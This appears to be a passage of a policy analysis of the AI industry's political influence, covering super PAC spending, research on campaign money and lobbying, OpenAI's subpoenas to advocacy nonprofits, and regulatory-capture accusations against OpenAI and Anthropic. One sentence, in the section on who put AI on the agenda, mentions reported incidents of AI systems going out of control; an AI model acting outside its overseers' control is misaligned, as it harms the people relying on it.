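Stan reported that Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The results were bad for Leading the Future, but a group that spent mostly on Democrats would have done well in 2026 whatever its position on AI.

Leading the Future had been more restrained in June, after its best-known target, Bores, lost. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told Axios only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The group had little to celebrate, because the seat went to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

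In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working, even though OpenAI's president was one of the main donors to Leading the Future. But Altman had reasons to distance his company from that network, which had angered OpenAI's staff, and he was speaking a month before the general election. His judgement fits the later election results, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the spending affected private meetings or led legislators not to write certain bills.

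### Can money win elections?

Candidates who spend more usually win more, but donors also prefer likely winners, so the correlation is weak evidence that spending wins votes. Levitt (1994) partly avoided this problem in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* by studying US House races in which the same two candidates had run against each other before. Their personal appeal should have been roughly the same each time, so it was less likely to distort the estimated effect of spending. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

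Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and mail, so they provide less evidence about television. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label.

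These findings suggest that the AI networks had good reason to concentrate on primaries. Crypto groups' results also support this. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners, according to White. Fairshake lost three out of four competitive general elections. But these are too few races to establish a rule, and the Bores primary showed that a well-funded attack can attract even more money for its target.

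A related puzzle is why companies don't spend far more on politics if it gets them what they want. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) compared the roughly $3 billion that candidates, parties and groups spent on the 2000 elections with a federal budget of nearly $2 trillion. If contributions reliably bought policy, they would have been a great bargain, and companies would have kept giving until the bargain disappeared. But most companies gave much less than the law allowed.

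The three researchers also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change legislators' votes. In about three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes away from what donors wanted. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as people give to charity. Individuals supplied most of the money, usually in small amounts.

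The study's explanation is less convincing for the AI super PACs. The study predates *Citizens United*, and a venture capital firm that gives tens of millions of dollars to a network with a stated policy aim is not behaving like an ordinary citizen who gives $100. Still, the evidence on votes is a good reason to doubt that a contribution alone turns an opponent of the industry into a supporter.

### What donors and lobbyists get

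The evidence that money buys access is stronger. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a liberal advocacy group that was seeking support for a bill. The group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who lived in the district and had all donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose whether each request described them as "local constituents" or "local campaign donors" and kept the rest of the request the same.

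Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the meeting request mentioned donations. Because the wording was assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by donors being better informed or already friendly with the office. The experiment measured who attended a meeting, not whether the meeting changed a vote, and it involved only one group and one bill. No comparable experiment covers people who give millions to a super PAC, but they probably have no more trouble getting a meeting than these donors did.

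A meeting gives a company the chance to lobby, but lobbying often fails too. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues through Congress and federal agencies between 1999 and 2002 for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They chose the issues by asking a random selection of lobbyists what they had recently worked on, then interviewed more than 300 people on different sides. The side with more money, staff or members won only slightly more often than the other.

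One reason is that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, so two coalitions may have similar resources. Another is that existing policy has a large advantage. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy didn't change over the four years. Past contests had shaped that policy, so wealthy interests may have won long before the study began.

This helps explain why AI companies can look both weak and strong in the same Congress. When they ask Congress to override state laws, they need it to act, and in 2025 the Senate refused by 99 votes to 1. But Congress usually doesn't act, so companies that oppose new federal duties can get their way for years without winning a vote.

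Small effects can also be worth paying for. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) used data on all federal energy legislation from 2007 and 2008, and the energy industry's lobbying on it, to estimate how much the spending changed each policy's chance of becoming law. The effect was very small, but the average return on lobbying was over 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

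Lobbying can be profitable even when it barely changes policy. Suppose a policy is worth $500 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.46 percentage points. The expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130 percent on the cost of lobbying, yet an observer would see almost no difference in what Congress did. Kang's figures depend on a model of how companies choose their spending, and they come from an older industry whose interests are easier to price. But they show why an AI company might keep lobbying after repeated defeats.

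### Whose preferences predict policy

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, asked more broadly whose preferences government policy follows. They checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 proposed policy changes within four years, using proposals that national pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They compared the outcomes with the views of people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and with the positions of major interest groups.

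Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people had close to zero effect on policy once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, although middle-income views appeared to matter when considered alone. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when only a fifth of affluent people favoured it, compared with about 45 percent when four-fifths did.

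Critics have given good reasons to doubt that this proves the rich run the country, as many readers concluded. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien 2017) points out that majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups agreed on about nine-tenths of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) argues that the two groups' views are so closely correlated that the statistical method tends to understate the influence of ordinary citizens.

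Gilens has replied that people who get their way mainly when the affluent agree with them do not really control policy. That is a fair point about democracy, but it doesn't justify the strongest reading of the numbers. The study also measured opinions rather than donations, and a household at the 90th percentile is far from rich enough to fund a super PAC, so the study can't show what $79 million of AI money bought. It does support the more modest claim that majority backing for AI regulation, which polls have repeatedly found, won't be enough to get a law passed.

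### Has the money frightened legislators?

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) offers another explanation for why there is so little money in politics. An interest group can threaten to fund a legislator's opponent, and the legislator may cooperate to prevent it. The public then sees only a small contribution, or none, so election spending would be a poor guide to influence.

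Crypto donors have encouraged this fear. After Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The Argument, an online magazine, has written that Fairshake's campaigns probably made many other candidates very hesitant to propose rules for crypto. That is plausible, but it is an opinion, not a finding. In 2026 Brown won a Senate seat despite the $64 million crypto groups spent on the race, which should make the threat less frightening.

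Good evidence that super PACs deter AI legislation would be a case in which a legislator withdrew or weakened a bill after a super PAC's threat, and staff said in messages or testimony that the threat was the reason. Changed votes could also be evidence. A researcher might compare legislators who expected a difficult primary with similar ones in safe seats, before and after the super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. If only the vulnerable legislators turned against AI bills, fear of the super PAC would be a likely explanation, though the researcher would have to account for pressure from party leaders and changes in voters' views on AI.

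No such case has come to light for AI. In the clearest public example of pressure on a sponsor, the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate. Manny Rutinel, the Democrat who won Colorado's 8th District, had sponsored a bill that *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill.

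Fiefia and Rutinel prove that legislators can defy the industry and win, but others may still have been deterred. Deterrence is hard to detect because a legislator who quietly decides not to write a bill leaves no vote to count and has no reason to tell a reporter. Interviews with former staff may eventually reveal such cases. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that AI money silenced legislators, but there is little evidence that it did.

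The threat may also have weakened since the summer. A news article reposted by Encode AI quotes an anonymous person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy, who thought the group was unlikely to attack another candidate the way it attacked Bores. Some candidates may welcome the industry's opposition if they believe it will bring them publicity and donations.

### Who put AI on the agenda?

The two largest networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital ads largely avoided AI, according to Curi. Groups that wanted stricter rules were more willing to mention it. Guardrails Alliance ran ads in four states about candidates' positions on AI, and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records on it. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and the cost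 of living.

Leading the Future may have helped its opponents by drawing attention to AI. Bores said that the spending on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. But he had an obvious interest in presenting his defeat as useful, and the public had other reasons to think about AI. Voters were worried about their jobs, and on the day of the general election they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Hashim and Irwin also point to recent incidents in which AI systems went out of control.

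The issues officials discuss in Washington can differ from those debated in campaigns. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the issues lobbyists worked on had little in common with the problems the public considered most important. An industry could therefore lose the public argument about AI and still decide much of what officials discuss, for example by keeping them busy debating which state laws to override. Election results can't show whether this has happened, and most lobbying meetings leave no public record.

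### Can a failed attempt still be illegitimate?

Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture requires a shift in policy, so a failed attempt doesn't qualify, but it can still be unfair. Offering an official a bribe is a federal crime even if the official refuses, and the same reasoning applies to conduct that is legal but wrong. The influencers whom Build American AI paid to promote the industry misled their audience whether or not anyone's vote changed. Success also wouldn't excuse the Public First network for leaving voters unable to find out who supplied most of its money.

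Judging campaigns only by their results would also let a company keep trying a dishonest tactic until it worked. The company could fail nine times and face criticism only for the tenth attempt, when it was too late to stop it. Outsiders can usually check whether a campaign hid its donors or misstated a bill long before they can tell whether it changed the law.

Failure weakens some complaints. A network that spends millions and gets nothing is less worrying under the proportion test, at least for now. A large, honest and fully disclosed campaign that loses has mostly wasted its donors' money.

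Spending to sway an election can do harm regardless of who wins. Candidates who saw outside groups answer the attacks on Bores may conclude that they can't take a strong position on AI without wealthy backers of their own.

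## OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups

In 2025 OpenAI sent third-party subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits. A third-party subpoena is a legal order for someone who is not a party to a lawsuit to hand over documents or testify. The recipients had questioned or campaigned against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and one was also lobbying for SB 53, California's AI transparency bill. OpenAI said it was checking whether Elon Musk or another competitor was behind its critics. Several recipients accused the company of intimidation.

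### How a lawsuit can reach outsiders

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can require the other to hand over evidence, a process called discovery. Either side can also use a subpoena to demand evidence from outsiders, such as a bank or a former employee, who may have documents that neither party holds. In federal court, a party's lawyer can issue the subpoena without asking a judge first, but a recipient who ignores it can still be held in contempt of court.

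Under the federal rules, lawyers can demand only information that is relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and the demand must be proportionate. Proportionality depends on how much the information matters, whether the party seeking it could get it more easily elsewhere, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Lawyers who send a subpoena must also take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue work and expense. If they don't, a judge can make them or their client pay the recipient's legal fees.

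A subpoena's recipient can send written objections, usually within 14 days, and then keep the disputed documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order their release. The recipient can also ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, which costs more. Parties to a lawsuit also ask judges to order each other to release documents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) deals with such a request, which two of Musk's companies filed in a separate case and OpenAI opposed.

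Lawyers often start with broad demands and expect to negotiate narrower ones. A large company can treat that as routine, but a group with three employees has to find a lawyer just to learn which demands it can refuse.

### Protection for members and donors

Advocacy groups can also object on constitutional grounds. In 1956 Alabama tried to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a state court ordered it to hand over the names and addresses of all its members in the state. The NAACP produced most of the other records but withheld the names, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), a unanimous Supreme Court held that forcing the NAACP to identify its members would violate their freedom of association, even though Alabama had not forbidden anyone to join. Members who had been publicly identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats of violence,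 so disclosure would discourage people from joining.

*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) applied the principle to discovery in a lawsuit brought by private citizens. Two same-sex couples challenging Proposition 8, the ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California, sought internal messages from the campaign behind it. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the campaign, so a rule that a civil rights organisation had won protected opponents of same-sex marriage. Under the court's test, a group that resists a demand must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant, that it has tailored its request carefully, and that it can't get the information another way.

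*Perry* protects a campaign's private discussions of strategy and messages. An advocacy group's emails to a legislator's office would be harder to withhold on this ground, though the group could still object that they were irrelevant. The decision also binds only federal courts in the western states, and a court near the recipient usually hears a dispute over a third-party subpoena. A federal judge in Oklahoma, where one nonprofit's founder lived, would have had to follow *NAACP v. Alabama* but not *Perry*.

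Many states also have anti-SLAPP laws, which target suits meant to silence critics (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"). Under California's law, people sued over their public advocacy can ask a judge to dismiss the suit early, and if they succeed, the plaintiff normally pays their legal fees. These laws are poorly suited to discovery. OpenAI had not sued the nonprofits, so there was no claim against them to dismiss. The case was also in federal court, where judges disagree about how far such state laws apply. That left the nonprofits with the ordinary discovery rules, under which a recipient usually pays its own lawyers even if its objections succeed.

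### What OpenAI demanded

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning the organisation's nonprofit mission. OpenAI responded with counterclaims that Musk was harassing it through public remarks, legal actions and a "sham bid" to buy its assets. According to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims proceed on August 12, 2025. Evidence that Musk was secretly paying groups to attack OpenAI might have supported the counterclaims, so the company had a legal reason to ask about him.

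Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI by October: Encode, the Midas Project, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). OpenAI also served some of their leaders personally.

Encode had played a small part in the case by filing an amicus brief, a written argument from a non-party, in support of some of Musk's claims. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had not filed one. Page was not a neutral observer, since he had worked with several of the subpoena recipients on a letter opposing the restructuring.

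The blogger thezvi transcribed the nine requests in OpenAI's subpoena to Encode in *OpenAI #15*, a post very hostile to the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had published the requests so that people could judge what the subpoena was about.

| Request | What OpenAI asked Encode for | Does it fit a search for hidden backing by Musk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode | Yes |
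| 2 | Documents on any coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Partly |
| 3 | Messages exchanged with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Partly |
| 4 | Documents on any donations, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | Records showing every funder, with amounts and dates | Partly |
| 6 | All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, or changes to it | No |
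| 7 | All documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | Only where Musk was involved |
| 8 | Documents on any role Musk had in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | All documents about Musk's February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Mostly |

The requests named Meta and Zuckerberg because Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into his bid. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, had received $10 million from Musk in 2015 for research grants. That gift was public and ten years old, but it gave OpenAI more reason to ask about the institute than about the other groups.

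OpenAI made similar demands of the others. It asked the Midas Project to disclose all its funding sources and everything it had on OpenAI's governance and investors. Field reports that OpenAI asked LASST for its documents on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

### What the recipients describe

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The legislature was still considering SB 53. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill because he wanted the public to discuss the bill's merits, not a fight between Encode and OpenAI.

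Calvin believes OpenAI used its dispute with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Encode had never taken money from Musk or spoken to him. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk, and Calvin accepted that this alone might have been in good faith. But OpenAI also demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thinks saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life".

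Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, was travelling when a man arrived at his home in Oklahoma with legal documents. His organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. It had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, and organised an open letter about the company's restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. But he later said in an interview, reported by Landymore, that the company wanted to know about every former employee his group had spoken to.

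Johnston's lawyers told him the demands were unreasonable and that he did not have to meet all of them. He then tried to buy insurance against future legal costs, but every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A watchdog without such insurance has to think harder before publishing anything a large company might sue over, so the subpoena could restrain Johnston's work even though he kept most of his documents.

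The demands could also affect people who never received one. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees. If OpenAI had obtained the Midas Project's messages, it would have learned who those employees were and what they had told Johnston. AI company employees who know about a danger may decide not to contact an advocacy group if their company can demand the group's emails.

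Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which gives grants in the Bay Area, said she and her colleagues had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that the foundation had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI did not have to take the foundation's word, but a sworn statement would have settled the point with less work than a demand for everything the foundation had about OpenAI's structure. Bell called the subpoena "clearly a fishing expedition" to discover the foundation's strategy.

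### Testing OpenAI's explanation

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with others who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the public should know if the groups' backers owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

A company that faces a wave of criticism while a rival is suing it may reasonably wonder whether the rival is funding the critics, and readers of the criticism would want to know too. Requests 1, 4 and 8 cover little more than this, and even thezvi did not fault OpenAI for request 4.

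The grounds for suspicion were weak, however. OpenAI suspected CANI partly because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street, formerly Tesla Street. Kwon also found it odd that a safety organisation would side with Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring, so Encode needed no encouragement from Musk to oppose it.

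Kwon also argued that an outsider that joins a lawsuit must expect "standard legal processes". Page replied that nonprofits often file amicus briefs on questions of public policy, that companies very rarely subpoena them for it, and that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Kwon's argument also can't explain the subpoenas to groups that had filed nothing. He said those groups had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. By that reasoning, anyone who publicly agrees with one side of a lawsuit could have to hand over documents to the other.

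Request 5, for a full list of funders, is the hardest to judge. A question about Musk alone might have missed money he sent through an intermediary. Still, OpenAI had narrower options. It could have asked only about large donations, or for a sworn statement that no competitor had supplied money, and then asked more questions if the answers looked suspicious. A judge could also have let OpenAI's outside lawyers see the list without showing it to the company. OpenAI could also have demanded records of Musk's payments from Musk himself, who was a party to the case.

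The question about competitors does not justify request 6, however it is framed. OpenAI had its own governance records, and a critic's notes on OpenAI's governance would not show who funds the critic unless they happened to mention it. The request would, however, have shown OpenAI what its opponents planned to tell the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing the restructuring at the time.

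Request 7 is worse because it covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI" and mentions Musk's involvement only as one thing the documents might show. Kwon answered that "all" is standard language, which lawyers then negotiate down. That may explain the word, but fewer emails about the bill would have been just as irrelevant to whether Musk was harassing OpenAI. Kwon also said OpenAI had been asking for some time who funded Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53, so the company was interested in the bill and had not included it by accident.

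OpenAI's claim that it "did not oppose" SB 53 is also a weak defence. While legislators were negotiating the bill, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements, whereas Kwon described it as harmonising the bill with other standards. Either way, OpenAI wanted to change a bill that Encode supported, and it was demanding Encode's private messages about that bill.

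Kwon has a better answer to the complaint about the deputy. He said that OpenAI's law firm used its regular vendor, that deputies often deliver legal papers as a second job, and that the vendor had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin recalls being so surprised that he gave the deputy a fist bump. Someone has to deliver a subpoena to the person it names, so a visit at dinner time is poor evidence of intimidation, much weaker than the contents of the papers.

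### What the courts decided

No judge appears to have ruled on Encode's subpoena, because OpenAI did not press it. Encode objected in writing and handed over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had a civil exchange in which Encode's lawyer said some of the documents did not exist and refused to provide others. Discovery had closed by the time Kwon wrote, in October 2025.

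A magistrate judge restricted OpenAI's wider inquiries. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on August 29 that the judge had blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI, and that questions about the offer and any role Meta or Zuckerberg had in it would have to wait. Field quotes a judge who had earlier allowed discovery on Musk's attempts to acquire the company but was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". This suggests that the judge thought OpenAI was stretching a limited permission, but it was not a finding that the subpoenas to nonprofits were abusive. OpenAI served another subpoena, on the Future of Life Institute, on October 2.

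In July, Gonzalez Rogers had criticized Musk as well as OpenAI, saying that both parties "have repeatedly over-litigated this case", according to MLex's *OpenAI defenses in Musk lawsuit over nonprofit status narrowed by US judge* (2025). Musk also wanted her to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims on free-speech grounds. According to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*, he argued that the counterclaims targeted his warnings to the two attorneys general, whom some of the nonprofits were also petitioning.

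The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The Free Press Journal's *The judge jury never actually ruled on the merits* reported that Musk planned to appeal.

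OpenAI's victory is therefore not evidence for or against the suspicion behind the subpoenas. The jurors did not reach the company's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly, and that defence concerned his hiring of OpenAI's staff, not payments to nonprofits, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI has not made public any evidence that Musk funded or directed Encode or the Midas Project.

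### Were the critics punished?

The fourth test is whether a tactic makes it costlier to speak, and these subpoenas did so for organisations with as few as one employee. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying would require expensive searches and that fighting the subpoenas would cost about as much. He thought broad demands might suit a case between two giant companies but were "really oppressive" for nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

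OpenAI is unlikely to have subpoenaed these groups if they had said nothing about the restructuring. That doesn't prove retaliation, because a company looking for its critics' secret backers has to investigate its critics. Some of the requests are stronger evidence because they fitted OpenAI's stated purpose poorly. OpenAI didn't need everything a nonprofit had written about a state bill to find out whether Musk was funding it.

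Nobody has produced an internal message showing that OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered technology lawsuits for 20 years, suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive outside lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he didn't think this was much of an excuse. Lee's suggestion also became a less plausible explanation of the company's attitude once Kwon had read the complaints and called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation".

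Some people at OpenAI disagreed with him. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" that the subpoenas did not seem great. He accepted that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public. He warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He also recalled an earlier crisis over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI had corrected that mistake after a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke out. Steven Adler, another former employee, suspected that almost none of the staff knew about the subpoenas.

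The requests about Musk pass the test, but requests 6 and 7 fail it, whatever OpenAI's leaders intended, because they burdened lawful advocacy without serving the company's stated purpose. The damage was limited. OpenAI did not enforce Encode's subpoena, California enacted SB 53, and both Calvin and Johnston kept criticising the company. But Johnston said the tactic might have worked on him if he had been a little less experienced, and any groups it silenced would be unlikely to say so publicly.

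The same judgment would apply if the sides were reversed. If Encode sued OpenAI and subpoenaed the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium on state AI laws, for its full donor list and all the emails it had sent about the moratorium, Encode might have good reason to ask whether OpenAI had paid the institute. But it would have no better claim to the names of other donors or to the emails than OpenAI had to Encode's messages about SB 53.

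### The critics' own donors

The nonprofits do less well on the disclosure test. Many advocates of AI regulation want companies to reveal their political spending, and Encode was trying to change a law that would bind OpenAI. Kwon said Encode's funding had not been "fully disclosed". Voters and legislators have as much reason to ask who pays for a campaign for SB 53 as for one against it. A group that keeps large donors secret does badly on this test unless those donors face a real danger, and a general dislike of OpenAI's methods doesn't show that they do. The case for an exception is stronger for small donors and for confidential sources who work in the industry.

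But a subpoena is a bad way to achieve disclosure. A disclosure law applies to both sides, lets donors know in advance what will become public, and makes the information available to everyone. OpenAI chose its targets from among its own critics, sought the names of people who may have given believing they would stay private, and would have been the first to see those names. It also took a more suitable route in 2025, when it asked California's political ethics regulator to investigate CANI for breaking lobbying laws and concealing ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). A complaint to a regulator can also burden a small group, but a public official decides whether the accusation deserves an investigation and what the group must hand over.

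OpenAI has not always met the standard that O'Leary set for its critics. Drawing on reporting by the San Francisco Standard, da Costa writes in *OpenAI Secretly Funded Child Safety Coalition Pushing AI Age Laws* that the company pledged up to $10 million to a coalition promoting a California bill on children's use of AI. Some nonprofits that worked with the coalition did not know OpenAI was funding it and felt deceived when they found out.

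## When support for regulation serves the companies that support it

A company can profit from strict rules if its smaller competitors find them harder to obey. Stigler described this kind of capture in 1971, and opponents of AI regulation now accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of it. Both companies have asked for safety requirements that would cost them money, but they could still benefit if the same requirements hurt their rivals far more.

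### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle recalled reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He expected industries to oppose costly rules, but some of their representatives feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of those rules. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays, which Baptists lobby for on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support the laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day.

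The theory explains why a law attracts support, but it can't show that the law is bad. If closing the bars reduces drunkenness, it does so no matter how much the bootleggers earn. The bootleggers' influence would show in the details of the law. Baptists would also want the police to stop illegal sales, while bootleggers would want a law that closed the bars but left their own trade alone.

Economists call the bootleggers' strategy raising rivals' costs, a term that Steven Salop and David Scheffman introduced in 1983. A company can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs if its competitors' costs rise more. In the *Pennington* case, for example, higher minimum wages would have raised every coal mine's costs, but large mechanised mines' costs would have risen less because they needed fewer workers per ton.

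Suppose an AI safety law costs every developer $20 million a year for testers, auditors and lawyers. For a large developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.2 percent of revenue. For ten small developers that each have $50 million in yearly revenue and $5 million in profit, it is 40 percent of revenue, so all ten start losing $15 million a year and close.

The small developers' customers had been spending $500 million a year. If the large developer wins $150 million of that and keeps 40 percent as profit, it gains $60 million, three times the $20 million the law costs it. It profits from the law if it wins more than $50 million of those sales. But if the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small developers survive and the large one pays the $20 million without gaining their customers.

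| | No size threshold | Threshold of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each small developer | Loses $15 million a year and closes | Keeps its $5 million profit |
| Large developer's compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Large developer's profit from new customers | $60 million | None |
| Large developer's overall result | Gains $40 million | Loses $20 million |

A size threshold doesn't remove every advantage, because some rules burden companies differently depending on how they release their models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if regulators find a danger, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. A law that lets the government reverse a release would therefore burden developers of open models more, even among large companies.

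### OpenAI's call for licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Critics soon accused OpenAI of trying to keep new competitors out of the market. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, and warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Meta was giving its models away, so it had its own commercial reason to oppose licences.

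OpenAI partly answered this criticism within a week of the hearing, when it wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. People independent of OpenAI also supported licensing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the company, called for a new agency at the same hearing.

In June 2023 *Time* reported on documents showing that OpenAI had pressed EU officials to soften the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In a 2022 paper for those officials, the company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have brought strict duties.

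OpenAI's support for licensing and its resistance to the European rules don't strictly contradict each other. Altman wanted licences for very capable systems, while the European rules would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling. A company can also sincerely support regulation and think that a particular bill covers the wrong things. But OpenAI was enthusiastic about an American agency that nobody had designed yet, and it resisted a law that was about to bind it. It later opposed SB 1047 and, in 2025, proposed a purely voluntary federal arrangement. Because OpenAI gave up on licensing so easily, excluding competitors was probably not its main reason for proposing it. The record better fits a company that supported regulation in general but disliked most of the specific rules it faced.

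### David Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's chief adviser on AI in 2025, has made the charge of regulatory capture most persistently. 404 Media reported that in October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

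Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's role in state AI legislation. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken its enforcement. Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act. Many of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 had little to do with advanced models.

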